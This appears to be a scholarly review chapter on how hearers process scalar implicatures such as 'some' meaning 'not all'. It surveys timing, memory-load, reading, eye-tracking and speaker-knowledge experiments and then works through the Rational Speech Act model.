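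Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, took away the participants' freedom to decide when to answer. Feedback first trained one group of students to call the underinformative sentences true and another group to call them false. Then the words of each sentence appeared one by one, and a tone sounded at one of eight delays after the start of the last word, from 27 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds. Participants had to press a key within 300 milliseconds of the tone, whether or not they were sure. At the shortest delays they could only guess, and at the longest they were as accurate as they were ever going to be. The researchers fitted a curve to the accuracy in between:

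d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that

The measure d′ shows how well participants distinguish sentences that call for different answers, after correcting for any preference for one key. Accuracy starts to rise above chance at time δ, increases at a rate given by β, and levels off at λ. If people reach "not all" first and then struggle to check it, accuracy should rise above chance earlier for the enriched reading than for the literal one, even if it levels off lower.

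| | Literal reading | Enriched reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy leaves chance (δ) | 320 ms | 390 ms |
| Time constant of the rise (1/β) | 268 ms | 602 ms |
| Final accuracy (λ) | 3.29 | 2.68 |

Accuracy on the enriched reading rose above chance later and then increased more slowly. By these figures, 800 milliseconds after the last word appeared, the literal group had reached 83 per cent of its final accuracy and the enriched group only 49 per cent. The enriched group, trained to answer "false", initially gave more and more wrong "true" answers compared with its errors on control sentences, and the number began to fall only after about 700 milliseconds. The literal group, trained to answer "true", showed no such rise in wrong "false" answers. It looks as if the enriched group passed through the literal reading first. Under the default model, the literal group should instead have passed through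 the enriched reading.

A defender of defaults can still say that hearers draw the inference and cancel it quickly, before checking starts, and that the long check on the stronger proposition hides the time spent cancelling. To test this, Bott and colleagues compared "Some elephants are mammals" with "Only some elephants are mammals" in people trained to reject both. The two sentences require the same check, but hearers of plain "some" have to infer what "only" makes explicit. Accuracy rose above chance at 390 milliseconds for "only some" and 450 for "some", and stopped rising at the same level for both. When the researchers fitted each person's curve separately, the gap was 120 milliseconds, slightly less than the 140 milliseconds between the enriched and literal readings in the first experiment.

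A third experiment compared "at least some" with "some" in people trained to read "some" literally. Most analyses found no difference between the two, and any difference was smaller than the one between "only some" and "some". The extra time people take with "some" therefore comes from something specific to reaching "not all", perhaps the epistemic step, and not merely from having to choose between two readings.

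These comparisons answer the objection only for the start of the curve. In the first experiment, the enriched curve also rose far more slowly than the literal one, while the curves for "some" and "only some" showed no such difference. Bott and colleagues tentatively suspect that this part of the delay comes from the more complicated proposition. It is also unclear how closely the task resembles understanding somebody, since each participant judged more than 1,400 sentences after learning which answer the experimenters wanted. The researchers had to exclude two people from the third experiment because they had noticed that the last word alone gave some answers away.

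### What a "false" answer means

All these timings measure inference only if people who answer "false" have inferred "not all", which Katsos and Bishop had already questioned. Mikhail Kissine and Philippe De Brabanter tested this in 2023. Participants saw an athlete with twelve green balls, each standing for a successful shot, and judged the sentence "The player scored with some balls". They then chose between two paraphrases, "some, maybe all the balls" and "some, but not all the balls". Many of those who had answered "false" chose "some, maybe all". Kissine and De Brabanter concluded that people reject such sentences without drawing the implicature, which would mean that Bott and Noveck measured how long people take to object to a weak statement.

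Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott (2026), in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, re-examined the raw data. In the second of the three studies, 35 per cent of the paraphrases chosen after a "false" answer were "some, but not all", against 4 per cent after a "true" answer. In the third, which asked whether the sentence was a suitable thing to say, the figures were 48 and 8 per cent. The answer and the paraphrase are clearly connected. Bull-Morales and her colleagues also suggest, though they admit this is largely speculation, that participants matched the paraphrase to the picture, which contradicted "some, but not all" because it showed that the player had scored with every ball.

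Bull-Morales and colleagues ran three experiments, with 52, 103 and 100 participants, that used sentences about categories such as elephants and mammals and also let people choose "neither". The paraphrases matched people's answers more often than chance would predict, and more often still among people who always judged the sentences the same way. However, the researchers acknowledge that some participants may reject underinformative sentences without inferring "not all". The linking hypothesis therefore seems good enough for comparing averages but is unreliable for deciding what any one person inferred.

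### Judging sentences while remembering dots

Researchers can also interfere with the inference by using a dual task, in which people do two things at once and one of them takes up working memory, the limited capacity for holding and handling information over a few seconds. If drawing an implicature also needs working memory, people should draw fewer implicatures when the memory task is harder. The default model predicts that, if anything, they will draw more, because on that model people need working memory to cancel an implicature.

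In "When people are more logical under cognitive load" (2007), Wim De Neys and Walter Schaeken had participants memorise a pattern of dots, judge a sentence and then reproduce the pattern. When the pattern was complicated, participants gave fewer enriched answers to sentences like "Some elephants are mammals". Their answers to sentences like "Some mammals are elephants", which is true on either reading, did not change.

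As with response times, the difficulty might come from checking the stronger proposition. Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures: working memory and a comparison with only*, therefore added sentences with "only some". Their 16 French-speaking participants saw a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds. In the easy condition it held three dots in a straight line, and in the hard condition four dots scattered in three separate pieces. Participants reproduced the easy patterns correctly 95 per cent of the time and the hard ones 74 per cent, and the researchers dropped the trials with incorrect reproductions.

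When people held an easy pattern in mind, they answered "false" to sentences like "Some snakes are reptiles" 54 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a hard pattern. For "Only some snakes are reptiles", the rates were 72 per cent with an easy pattern and 79 per cent with a hard one, which is not a reliable difference.

Marty and Chemla divide the inference into two steps. The hearer first decides whether to go beyond the literal reading, and then finds the stronger alternative, "all", and rules it out. "Only some" requires the second step but not the first. Since the dots affected "some" but not "only some", Marty and Chemla conclude that it is the decision that uses memory. They don't treat this as evidence against the grammatical account, although its silent "only" might seem to predict that the two kinds of sentence would behave alike. On that account, too, the hearer has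 to decide whether the silent "only" is there.

A twenty-point drop is large, but it comes from only 16 people. It could also have occurred because people busy with a pattern of dots noticed that "some" was too weak but did not bother to object. Responses to the sentences with "only" show that load did not make people accept plainly false statements, but not whether it made them more tolerant of true but unhelpful ones.

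*Some Alternatives?* (2016), a study of brain potentials (small voltage changes that scalp electrodes record after a stimulus), also raises this possibility. Participants watched for rare items among common ones and had to treat the single word "some" according to its literal or its enriched reading. After controlling for task demands, the study did not find a straightforward advantage for the literal reading. *Some Alternatives?* argues that part of the extra time and effort usually associated with the enriched reading comes from a general process of dealing with mismatches, and that accepting an underinformative sentence saves effort when little is at stake.

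### Reading "some" in a story

Pressing a key to judge whether elephants are mammals is unlike ordinary language use. Richard Breheny, Napoleon Katsos and John Williams (2006) avoided such judgements by timing how people read. In self-paced reading, a passage appears a few words at a time, and the reader presses a key to go on. If readers draw the inference when they reach "some" and it takes effort, they should spend longer there in a context that calls for "not all" than in one that doesn't.

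In one of their Greek passages, Mary asks John whether he means to put up all of his relatives in his tiny apartment, and he replies that he intends to host some of his relatives. In the other, Mary finds John cleaning and asks why, and he gives the same answer, but here it hardly matters whether all of them are coming. People read "some of his relatives" more slowly in the first story, as the effort account predicts. The researchers reported a similar slowdown for "the class notes or the summary" when the story favoured the reading "one but not both".

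Joshua Hartshorne and Jesse Snedeker noticed that the first story about John has already mentioned his relatives, so readers expect "some of them" at that point. Repeating a noun where a pronoun would do slows people down for reasons unrelated to implicature. The two passages about the class notes avoid this problem because neither mentions the notes beforehand, but they differ in almost every sentence, and any of those differences might have affected reading times.

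Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino (2013), in *The Realization of Scalar Inferences*, wrote pairs of passages that differed only in whether a question used "all" or "any". In one pair, Mary is preparing a party for John's relatives and asks him whether all of them, or any of them, are staying in his apartment. John says that some of them are, and adds that the rest will be in a hotel. The阶 phrase "the rest" tests whether the reader has inferred "not all" from "some". A reader who has should find the phrase easy to read, because they already have the remaining relatives in mind.

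The 28 participants read "the rest" roughly 5 per cent more slowly after the question with "any" than after the one with "all". When John said "only some of them", which makes "not all" explicit, the question made no reliable difference to how fast they read "the rest". So readers drew the inference more readily after the question with "all". But they read "some of them" and the next two segments no more slowly after that question. The researchers calculated that they had a 98 per cent chance of detecting a slowdown as large as the one in the Greek study.

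Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino think it unlikely that readers put off the inference until "the rest" made it necessary, because eye-tracking experiments have found signs of the inference before any mention of the remaining items. Another possibility is that reading times are too crude to register the effort. But Leon Bergen and Daniel Grodner found slower reading at "some" when they varied what the speaker knew, so the method can detect added effort in at least some circumstances.

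The result is awkward for both of the models that Bott and Noveck compare. The default model can explain why readers did not slow down, but it then needs a reason why they cancelled the inference after "any", since nothing in that story contradicts "not all" and "some but not all" would have answered Mary's question. The effort account can explain why readers drew the inference only where it was useful, but if drawing it took no effort, they had no reason to be so selective. Relevance theorists can fairly reply that they had said in advance that context can make the enriched reading easy, and that a question about "all" plausibly does so. But then a missing delay counts against their account only if they can say beforehand which contexts will have this effect.

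### Where listeners look

People tend to look at a thing as they realise that someone is talking about it, so tracking their eyes can show what they have understood before the sentence ends. Huang and Snedeker asked adults and children to point to the girl with some of the socks. In the display, she had two of the four socks, and another girl had all three soccer balls.

"Socks" and "soccer balls" begin with the same sounds, so listeners cannot tell from the start of the noun which girl is meant. At that point, "some" fits both girls if it is read literally, but only the girl with the socks if it is read as "some but not all". Listeners who infer "not all" at once should therefore look at her before they have heard the whole noun. With "all", "two" or "three" in place of "some", the word's literal meaning is enough to identify the right girl, so these instructions show how quickly people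 can find her without making an inference. Huang and Snedeker found that adults were substantially slower with "some".

In *"Some," and Possibly All, Scalar Inferences Are Not Delayed*, Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010) found that the delay disappeared when they changed two features of the experiment. They left out the instructions with number words, and they had the speaker run "some of" together as "summa" so that listeners could tell as early as possible that the speaker meant part of a set.

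Judith Degen and Michael Tanenhaus attributed the conflict to the number words. "Some" is a poor description of two socks if the speaker has been saying "two" throughout the session, so listeners take longer to connect the word with the girl. They tested this with a picture of a gumball machine. Blue and orange gumballs dropped from the upper part to the lower, giving the player all of one colour and only part of the other. A voice said, for instance, "You got some of the blue gumballs." When the only other quantifier in the session was "all", listeners understood "some" as quickly as "all". When the session also included "two", "three", "four" and "five", they were slower with "some". The speed of the same inference depended on what else the speaker might have said, as the constraint-based account predicts.

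Snedeker and Yi Ting Huang read the evidence differently. *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) tested the pronunciation and the number words separately and found that the pronunciation made no reliable difference. Speed depended instead on whether listeners could predict the description. If "some" always describes the girl with part of a set during a session, a listener can label her in advance and then only has to match the word to the label. Huang and Snedeker found that listeners looked at her early under those conditions, but not when the descriptions were less predictable. On their view, the fast responses are real but do not show a fast inference, because the listener had already labeled the girl before the sentence began.

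The two explanations are hard to separate, because removing the number words both takes away a better description and makes "some" more predictable. But the facts relevant to the older dispute are the same under either explanation. Listeners are sometimes as quick with "some" as with "all" and sometimes much slower, depending on the surrounding sentences.

### What each account has to explain

The strong default model fits these results worst. It is compatible with the lack of a slowdown in reading, but it predicts that hurried people will give more enriched answers than people with time to spare, and they gave fewer. Followers of Grice need not accept the model, however. Bott and colleagues think their results fit an ordinary Gricean derivation quite well, provided that hearers do not consider "all" when it is irrelevant to their purposes. In that case, people trained to read "some" literally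 would have had no inference to cancel. A neo-Gricean can also keep the claim that "some" usually conveys "not all" and give up the claim that hearers infer this automatically.

| Result | Default | Effort | Constraint-based | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched answers are slow, and rarer under a deadline | Conflicts | Predicted | Fits, if isolated sentences give weak support | No prediction |
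| "Some" is slower than "only some" | Conflicts | Predicted | Fits | Fits only if choosing the silent operator takes time |
| Memory load reduces enriched answers | Conflicts | Predicted | Fits | Fits if the choice needs memory |
| Reading is no slower at "some" after a question with "all" | Fits, but the cancellation after "any" needs explaining | Fits only if the question made the inference easy | Predicted | No prediction |
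| Number words slow down looks for "some" | Hard to explain | No specific prediction | Predicted | No prediction |

The effort account predicts the results of most experiments on isolated sentences, but Noveck and Sperber themselves say that other theories could make the same prediction about time, so confirming it only weakly supports relevance theory. The constraint-based account is compatible with every row of the table, but in several rows it explains the result only by assuming that the cues were strong or weak. The gumball experiment is better evidence for this account than the other experiments are, because Degen and Tanenhaus chose which cue to change before measuring how fast people responded.

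## Changing what the speaker knows, wants or is

Most of the timing experiments used sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", with no particular speaker for participants to reason about. But on Grice's account, the inference from "some" to "not all" depends on assumptions about the speaker. The hearer assumes that the speaker knows whether "all" is true, would say so if it were, and chose her words with the alternatives in mind. Experimenters can undermine each assumption without changing the sentence. This is the most direct test of Grice's account because it doesn't require a theory of how long an inference should take.

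### Letters that Laura has not opened

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, varied how much the speaker had seen. Fifty people recruited online read short scenarios. In one, Laura has received three letters at her company, where letters almost always have checks inside. She says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three letters, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants then divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks (none, one, two or three), betting more on those they thought likelier. Checks had to be common because otherwise a low bet on three might only mean that participants never expected three.

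When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet far less on three than on two, consistent with the usual "not all" inference. When she had looked at only one or two, they did not bet reliably more on two than on three, and they bet more on three than when she had looked at all the letters.

Participants placed a second bet, on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks. On average they put $27 on "yes" when she had looked at one letter, $35 when she had looked at two and $93 when she had looked at all three. Some reasonably suspected that she knew about letters she hadn't opened, since a person who has seen one letter would hardly say "some of the letters". For the main analysis, Goodman and Stuhlmüller kept only trials in which the participant bet at least $70 on the expected answer. That left 44 of the 50 trials with three letters seen, but only 32 with one and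 29 with two. This excluded a lot of data, but they also fitted a probabilistic model to all the trials, using each person's own bet about Laura's knowledge. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the average bets in this experiment and a second one.

The second experiment, with fifty more people, replaced "some" with a number. Many linguists think that "one" literally means "at least one" and that hearers infer "exactly one". Suppose Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check inside. If both had checks, she would have said "two", so one of them must be empty. The unopened letter may contain a check, so the total is one or two, but not three.

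| Letters Laura looked at | Number she gave | Totals still possible | How participants bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | One, two or three | No more on one than on two or three |
| Two | One | One or two | More on one than on three, but not more than on two |
| Two | Two | Two or three | No more on two than on three |
| Three | One | One | More on one than on two or three |
| Three | Two | Two | More on two than on three |

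The second row is the most informative. Participants seem to have worked out what Laura could have learned from two letters. If they had simply given up the inference whenever she had not seen all the letters, they would have had no reason to bet less on three.

### Speaker knowledge during the sentence

All these bets are compatible with Levinson's default account, on which a hearer may infer "not all" immediately, then cancel the inference when they remember that Laura has opened only one letter. Participants bet after any such cancellation would have happened, so their bets can't show whether it did.

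In *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, Bergen and Grodner (2012) timed people as they read sentences like "Some squirrels hibernate" in contexts where the speaker either should know or merely might know whether "all" was true. The speaker's knowledge immediately affected whether readers inferred "not all" or only that the speaker didn't know. It had no effect when the sentence stated the same meaning outright, so the effect was not just due to contexts with a knowledgeable speaker being easier or harder to read.

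Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), in *Taking the Epistemic Step*, tracked listeners' eye movements instead and used no scalar words. Participants watched someone put one spoon in each of two boxes, A and B, and then add a fork to box A, while another person described the events. A speaker who saw all this would mention the fork when talking about box A, so a listener who hears "put a spoon into" can guess that the next word will be "B". But if the speaker didn't see the fork being added, she thinks each box holds only a spoon and could be about to name either.

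Listeners were slower to look at box B when they knew that the speaker had missed the fork. They had seen the fork themselves in both conditions, so they would have looked at B equally early if they had relied only on their own knowledge. The result also shows that speaker knowledge affects inferences from expressions other than "some". In an example from Wilson and Katsos's *Speaker epistemic state and ad hoc quantity implicatures in children*, "John ate an apple for lunch" conveys that he ate nothing else only if the speaker knows what he had.

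Neither experiment rules out a default inference that hearers cancel within a fraction of a second. But the default account was attractive because hearers wouldn't need to think about the particular speaker, and they evidently do think about the speaker before the sentence ends.

### Does the epistemic step take effort?

If hearers consider what the speaker knows, this may take extra time. Spychalska and colleagues tested for this delay with a card game. Participants saw four open cards and two closed ones and heard remarks by a player called Lena, who hadn't seen the closed cards either. She talked either about "cards on the table", meaning the four open ones, or about "cards in the game", meaning all six. This let the researchers vary whether Lena had seen all the cards she was describing while keeping the picture the same.

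Suppose all four open cards show apples. "Some cards on the table contain apples" is underinformative, because Lena can see that they all do. "Some cards in the game contain apples" is sensible, because she can't know what the two closed cards show. Participants judged whether each remark was appropriate.

In the first experiment's main analysis of answers, 33 of the 44 people accepted both remarks, as the literal reading allows. The other eleven rejected the remark about the table, and ten of them accepted the one about the game. For a second experiment, the researchers invited people who had given an enriched answer in an online questionnaire. Eighteen rejected the remark about the table, and fifteen of them consistently accepted the one about the game. Across both experiments, 25 of the 29 people who enriched "some" when Lena could see all the cards did not enrich it when she could not.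 The instructions may have contributed to this result, since they told participants to call a remark appropriate only if Lena knew it was true.

To measure the effort of considering what a speaker knows, the researchers compared two remarks that these 25 people accepted. "Some cards in the game contain hedgehogs" raises no difficulty, because two open cards have no hedgehogs. When the remark is about apples instead, a listener inclined to infer "not all" has to consider whether Lena could know that.

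| Group | "Apples", cards in the game | "Hedgehogs", cards in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched "some" for the table, first experiment | 638 ms | 559 ms |
| Enriched "some" for the table, second experiment | 658 ms | 574 ms |
| Read "some" literally, first experiment | 574 ms | 578 ms |

The people who otherwise enriched "some" took about 80 milliseconds longer over the apples, while the literal readers took no longer. We would expect this if only people considering "not all" had to ask what Lena knew, but Spychalska and colleagues did not report a reliable difference between the groups on this comparison. Recordings of brain potentials gave similar but weak support. About 0.6 seconds after the word "apples" began, the enriching group showed a shift that memory researchers associate with going back over the context. The shift was statistically reliable in the first experiment, with nine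 people, but fell just short of reliability in the second, with fifteen.

*The Cost of the Epistemic Step* attributes the extra effort to checking Lena's knowledge and then holding back the inference. That is close to what Levinson would call cancellation, so the result doesn't clearly favour Grice over the default account. The same people were also slow when they did draw the inference, taking 692 milliseconds to reject the remark about apples on the table, compared with 587 for a plainly false one. The default account has more trouble explaining this delay.

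In a related eye-tracking study, *At least ignorance inferences come at a processing cost*, Alexandropoulou, Dotlacil and Nouwen (2016) found that numbers with "at least" took more effort to read when the speaker was ignorant than when she was knowledgeable. The extra effort makes sense if readers were inferring that she was unsure. Without that inference, one might have expected the reverse, since "at least three" suits an unsure speaker.

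### What the grammatical account can absorb

The grammatical account would gain support if hearers objected to "some" from an ignorant speaker. Spychalska and colleagues describe an experiment by Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector (2019) in which many did. Participants saw a full set of cards, all hearts, and two players, one of whom could see only part of the set. They judged whether each player "can say" that some of the cards are hearts. Up to 45 per cent of the answers were that the ignorant player could not.

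This is a much higher proportion than the four in 29 people who objected to Lena's remarks about the game. Several differences between the two designs could explain it. Dieuleveut's participants knew that all the cards were hearts, and may have judged the remark by their own knowledge instead of the player's. Katsos, de Linares and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective-taking in deriving implicatures*, also argue that the listener's own perspective matters. The ignorant player always appeared beside a knowledgeable one, which may have made her remark look worse. Participants may also have extended Gricean reasoning to the other player's inference, and thought that the ignorant player shouldn't say "some" because the other player would take her to have seen all the cards.

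Defenders of the grammatical account can also accommodate the opposite result by saying that a speaker's ignorance keeps "all" inactive. The account therefore allows an effect of knowledge but does not predict it.

The results for number words are harder for the grammatical theory to explain. Goodman and Stuhlmüller argue that even if ignorance could affect the grammatical mechanism, the theory would need further machinery to explain why hearers ruled out three but not two. A defender could say more simply that hearers take "the letters" to mean the two Laura has looked at, but this would explain the bets for "one" and not those for "some". If "only one" of those two letters has a check, the total is one or two, as the bets suggest. If "only some" of them have checks, exactly one does, and the total again cannot be three. Yet participants did not bet reliably less on three than on two when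 Laura had looked at two letters and said "some". The defender would have to explain why the silent "only" is present with "one" and absent with "some".

### Bad news put politely

A speaker may also know that "all" is true and have a reason not to say so. In a 2009 study, Jean-François Bonnefon, Aidan Feeney and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to imagine that they had given a speech and that an audience member told them either "Some people loved your speech" or "Some people hated your speech". Participants were more willing to think that everybody might have hated it than that everybody might have loved it. The audience member was equally well placed to know in both cases. But a tactful person who knew that everyone had hated the speech might well say "some", so hearers cannot assume that she would have said "all" if it were true.

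Grice's account explains why politeness should affect whether people infer "not all" from "some". A theory on which the inference is automatic could treat politeness as another reason for cancelling it, but would not explain why it is a reason. In a later study with Wim De Neys, Bonnefon and Feeney also reported that people reached the "possibly all" interpretation of such remarks slowly and with effort, although it is usually the faster interpretation in isolated sentences. This counts against any theory on which the literal reading is the easy starting point in every context.

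Diana Mazzarella, Noveck and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2018. Asking whether everybody might have hated the speech measures what the hearer believes about the audience. A hearer may understand that the speaker means "not everybody" but think she is just being kind. Mazzarella and her colleagues separated understanding the remark from deciding whether to believe it, and found that the delay with bad news came when hearers were deciding whether to believe it.

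This distinction also matters for Laura's letters, because participants bet on the letters, not on what she meant. A participant who took her to mean "not all" but then remembered that she had opened only one letter would disregard the claim and bet the same way as someone who never drew the inference. The bets are good evidence that hearers consider the speaker's knowledge before forming a belief, but weaker evidence about what they take her to mean. The eye movements towards box B avoid this problem, because the listeners already knew what was in the boxes and were only predicting what the speaker would say.

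### An adult, a child or a language model

Hearers can also doubt whether the speaker chose her words with the alternatives in mind. In experiments by Sarah Fairchild and Anna Papafragou, reviewed in *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026), people rated how much sense written sentences such as "Some people have noses with two nostrils" made. They gave higher ratings when a short biography presented the writer as a non-native speaker. In another experiment, both writers had moved from China, and participants were lenient only towards the one described as having a strong accent. They were apparently allowing for poor English, not reacting to nationality. However, these ratings may reflect tolerance, like the middle-sized strawberries that children gave Mr. Caveman, and do not show what participants took the writer to mean.

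Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) studied meaning more directly. Participants saw a red square, a red triangle and a third object, and received the message "red", supposedly from another adult or a four-year-old. The sender could also have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square". An adult who meant the triangle would probably have sent "triangle", so "red" should mean the square. Wu and Cai report that participants divided points among the three objects and gave the square fewer when they thought the message came from a child. The message and the objects were the same, so the difference must come from what participants believed about the sender. Participants varied a good deal, so the average does not describe how everyone treats a child's message.

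*The Effect of Speaker-Specific Information on Pragmatic Inferences* (Grodner and Sedivy, 2011) found a similar effect in eye movements. "Pick up the tall cup" normally leads listeners to look early at a tall cup shown alongside a short one, because a speaker would have no reason to call a lone cup "tall". These early looks disappeared when the experimenters described the speaker as having an impairment that affected language and the speaker also misnamed things and used needless adjectives. Needless adjectives without the description were not enough to remove them. In a later study by Gardner and colleagues, however, listeners who were given no such description stopped making the early looks after hearing a speaker who misnamed things and used both too many adjectives and too few.

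Rao, Wu and Cai made similar comparisons in 2025 with text that participants believed came from a language model or a person. One experiment presented remarks that didn't fit the situation. People usually took them as ironic from either source, but less readily from an artificial companion, perhaps because they thought a machine might have made a mistake. In another experiment, an implausible word produced a smaller brain response when readers thought a language model had written it, perhaps because they partly expected nonsense from a model. A grammatical mistake, however, produced a larger late response when they attributed it to the model.

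These experiments used irony and errors, not "some". They show that readers bring different expectations to a machine's words, but not whether people infer "not all" less often from a language model's "some". The answer may also change over time. Wu and Cai point out that the effects depend on what people believe about such systems, and that those beliefs should shift as the systems improve.

### Do people who reason better about minds infer more?

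In 2009 Judith Pijnacker and colleagues gave sentences like "Some sparrows are birds" to 28 autistic adults and 28 others, and the two groups were equally likely to give enriched answers. Coralie Chevallier and colleagues got a similar result in 2010 with autistic adolescents and the word "or". These results complicate the idea that "not all" comes from reasoning about the speaker, since people who find it harder to reason about other minds might then be expected to draw the inference less often.

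Questionnaires that measure autistic traits in the general population give mixed results. Mante Nieuwland and colleagues found the expected brain response to underinformative sentences only in people with few of these traits. In the card game, the ten people who dropped the inference when Lena was ignorant scored 11.8 on average, against 14.8 for the 33 literal readers (higher scores mean more autistic traits). The difference was not reliable, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Measures of memory and reasoning didn't distinguish the groups either.

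The link is clearer for other kinds of implied meaning. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, found that people who were better at reasoning about mental states were better at understanding indirect requests such as "It's cold in here". Ting Wang and colleagues reported that autistic children were less accurate than others at telling ironic remarks from sincere ones, especially when they had to rely on context. Wu and Cai suggest that autistic people have the relevant information about a speaker but give it less weight unless something directs them to it. They cite a study in which autistic adults were as good as others at noticing, when asked, that a sentence didn't suit the speaker's voice.

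"Some sparrows are birds" may be a poor test of reasoning about minds, because it is presented without a speaker and a participant can reject it just by noticing that "all" would be better. For Laura and Lena, Grice's account makes the sharper prediction that people who have trouble considering what others know will go on inferring "not all" when the speaker cannot know it. Equal rates of enrichment for isolated sentences therefore count against the idea that every scalar inference needs demanding reasoning about another mind, but not against the idea that hearers consult the speaker's knowledge when the situation draws attention to it, as with unopened letters and closed cards.

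## Probabilistic models of speaker and listener

Grice's argument leads a hearer either to "not all" or to no conclusion, but experimental results are usually a matter of degree. Participants bet somewhat less on one outcome than on another, or draw an inference 60 per cent of the time. To compare Grice's reasoning with such figures, researchers need a version of it that produces probabilities. The best known is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), Goodman and Frank present it as replacing Grice's maxims with one assumption, that speakers choose words that tell the listener as much as possible with as little effort as possible.

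### Three equations

The model starts from an imaginary listener who takes everything literally. A speaker chooses her words with this literal listener in mind. The actual listener knows this and works back from her words to the state of the world that probably led her to say them.

- Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)
- Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])
- Listener: L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) · P(s)

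Here s is a state of the world, such as "all the students passed", and u is an utterance. P(s) is the prior, the probability that a listener gives to s before anyone speaks. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is literally true in s and 0 otherwise. C(u) is the cost of saying u, which may depend on its length. The number α measures the speaker's rationality. When α is close to zero, she chooses almost at random among true utterances, and as it rises, she chooses the best one more often. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one gets probabilities by computing the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total. The listener's equation is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a state by the probability that the speaker would say u in that state.

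The link to Grice is easiest to see when all states are equally likely beforehand. The probability that the speaker chooses u is then proportional to

⟦u⟧(s) · (1/n)^α · exp(−α · C(u)),

where n is the number of states in which u is true. As *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* points out, these factors correspond to the maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. A false utterance has a probability of zero whatever the value of α, which fits the special weight Grice gave to truthfulness. The basic model has nothing that corresponds to "Be relevant". Modellers can add it by making the speaker care only about whether the listener gets the right answer to the question under discussion.

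### "Some" and "all", worked through

Suppose the two possible states, "some but not all passed" and "all passed", are equally likely. The speaker can say either "some" or "all", the cost term is zero for both, and α is 1.

1. "Some" is true in both states, so the literal listener gives each of them a probability of 1/2 when he hears it. "All" is true in only one state, so he gives that state a probability of 1.
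2. If not everyone passed, "some" is the speaker's only true option and she is certain to say it. If everyone passed, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, so she says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 1/3.
3. The listener hears "some". He would certainly have heard it if not everyone had passed, but only one time in three if everyone had. The probability of "not all" is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

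If α is 4, the weight of "some" when everyone passed falls to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The speaker then says "some" one time in seventeen in that case, and a listener who hears it gives "not all" a probability of 17/18.

Suppose the exam was easy and everybody gave a prior probability of 0.9 to all having passed. A literal listener who hears "some" still gives "all" a probability of 0.9, so the speaker gains little by saying "all". With α back at 1, she says "some" almost half the time when everyone has passed, and a listener who reasons about her choice gives "not all" a probability of only 0.19 on hearing "some".

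| Prior for "all" | α | Speaker says "some" when all passed | Listener's probability for "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

A more rational speaker hardly changes this result unless α is very high. One could still say that "some" implicates "not all", because it nearly doubles the probability of "not all" from 0.1. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* defines implicature this way, as a change from what the listener would believe based on the literal reading alone. But this listener should still answer "probably" if asked whether everyone passed.

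### Marbles that should have sunk

In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) tested whether people behave like this. Sixty participants read about events such as John throwing fifteen marbles into a pool, and estimated how many marbles sank. Their answers for ninety scenarios supplied the priors. Two more groups of 120 read the same scenarios, but were also told that John, who had seen what happened, said, "Some of the marbles sank." One group estimated the number that sank, and the other rated how likely it was that none, up to half, more than half or all of them had.

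Marbles nearly always sink, so the model predicts that listeners will still believe that all fifteen sank. Participants instead gave this a low probability. Their expectations about the objects reliably affected their answers, but far less than the model predicted. When John said something uninformative, such as "What a stupid thing to do", their estimates followed the priors closely, so they had not simply ignored what they knew about marbles.

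Degen and colleagues suggest that a listener who hears that only some marbles sank begins to wonder about the marbles. Perhaps they are hollow plastic, or thick algae cover the water. The repaired model adds a variable w for whether the situation is normal or "wonky". In a normal situation the listener uses the usual prior, and in a wonky one he treats every outcome as equally likely. He works out the state and the kind of situation together:

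L1(s, w | u) ∝ S1(u | s, w) · P(s | w) · P(w)

If the listener in the exam example starts with a 0.5 probability that the situation is wonky, hearing "some" raises it slightly, to 0.56, and the probability of "not all" rises from 0.19 to 0.50. The change is much greater with fifteen marbles. In a wonky situation, the sixteen possible outcomes, from none to fifteen sinking, are equally likely, so the prior probability that all of them sank is only 1/16.

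With α and P(w) fitted to the data, the average squared error fell from 14.53 to 2.15 for the number of objects, and from 0.07 to 0.01 for the probability of "all". An extra variable would be expected to improve the fit, so the final experiment is more persuasive. Another sixty people rated how likely it was that the objects were normal. With its parameters kept from the earlier experiments, the model predicts that "some" should make the objects seem odd when the event was either very unlikely or almost certain, and less odd in between. The ratings followed this pattern.

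It is less clear what people are revising. Degen and colleagues leave open whether they doubt the marbles, the water, or John's way of talking. In *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, He and Kaiser (2025) compared a listener who revises their view of the situation, one who decides the speaker is less rational than they thought, and one who does both. They found that uninformative remarks did not always prompt the extra inferences that the earlier work suggested they would.

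### A speaker who has not seen everything

So far the speaker has known the true state. If she has only made some observation x, she has to choose words that suit all the states x leaves open:

S1(u | x) ∝ exp(α · [E(log L0(s | u)) − C(u)])

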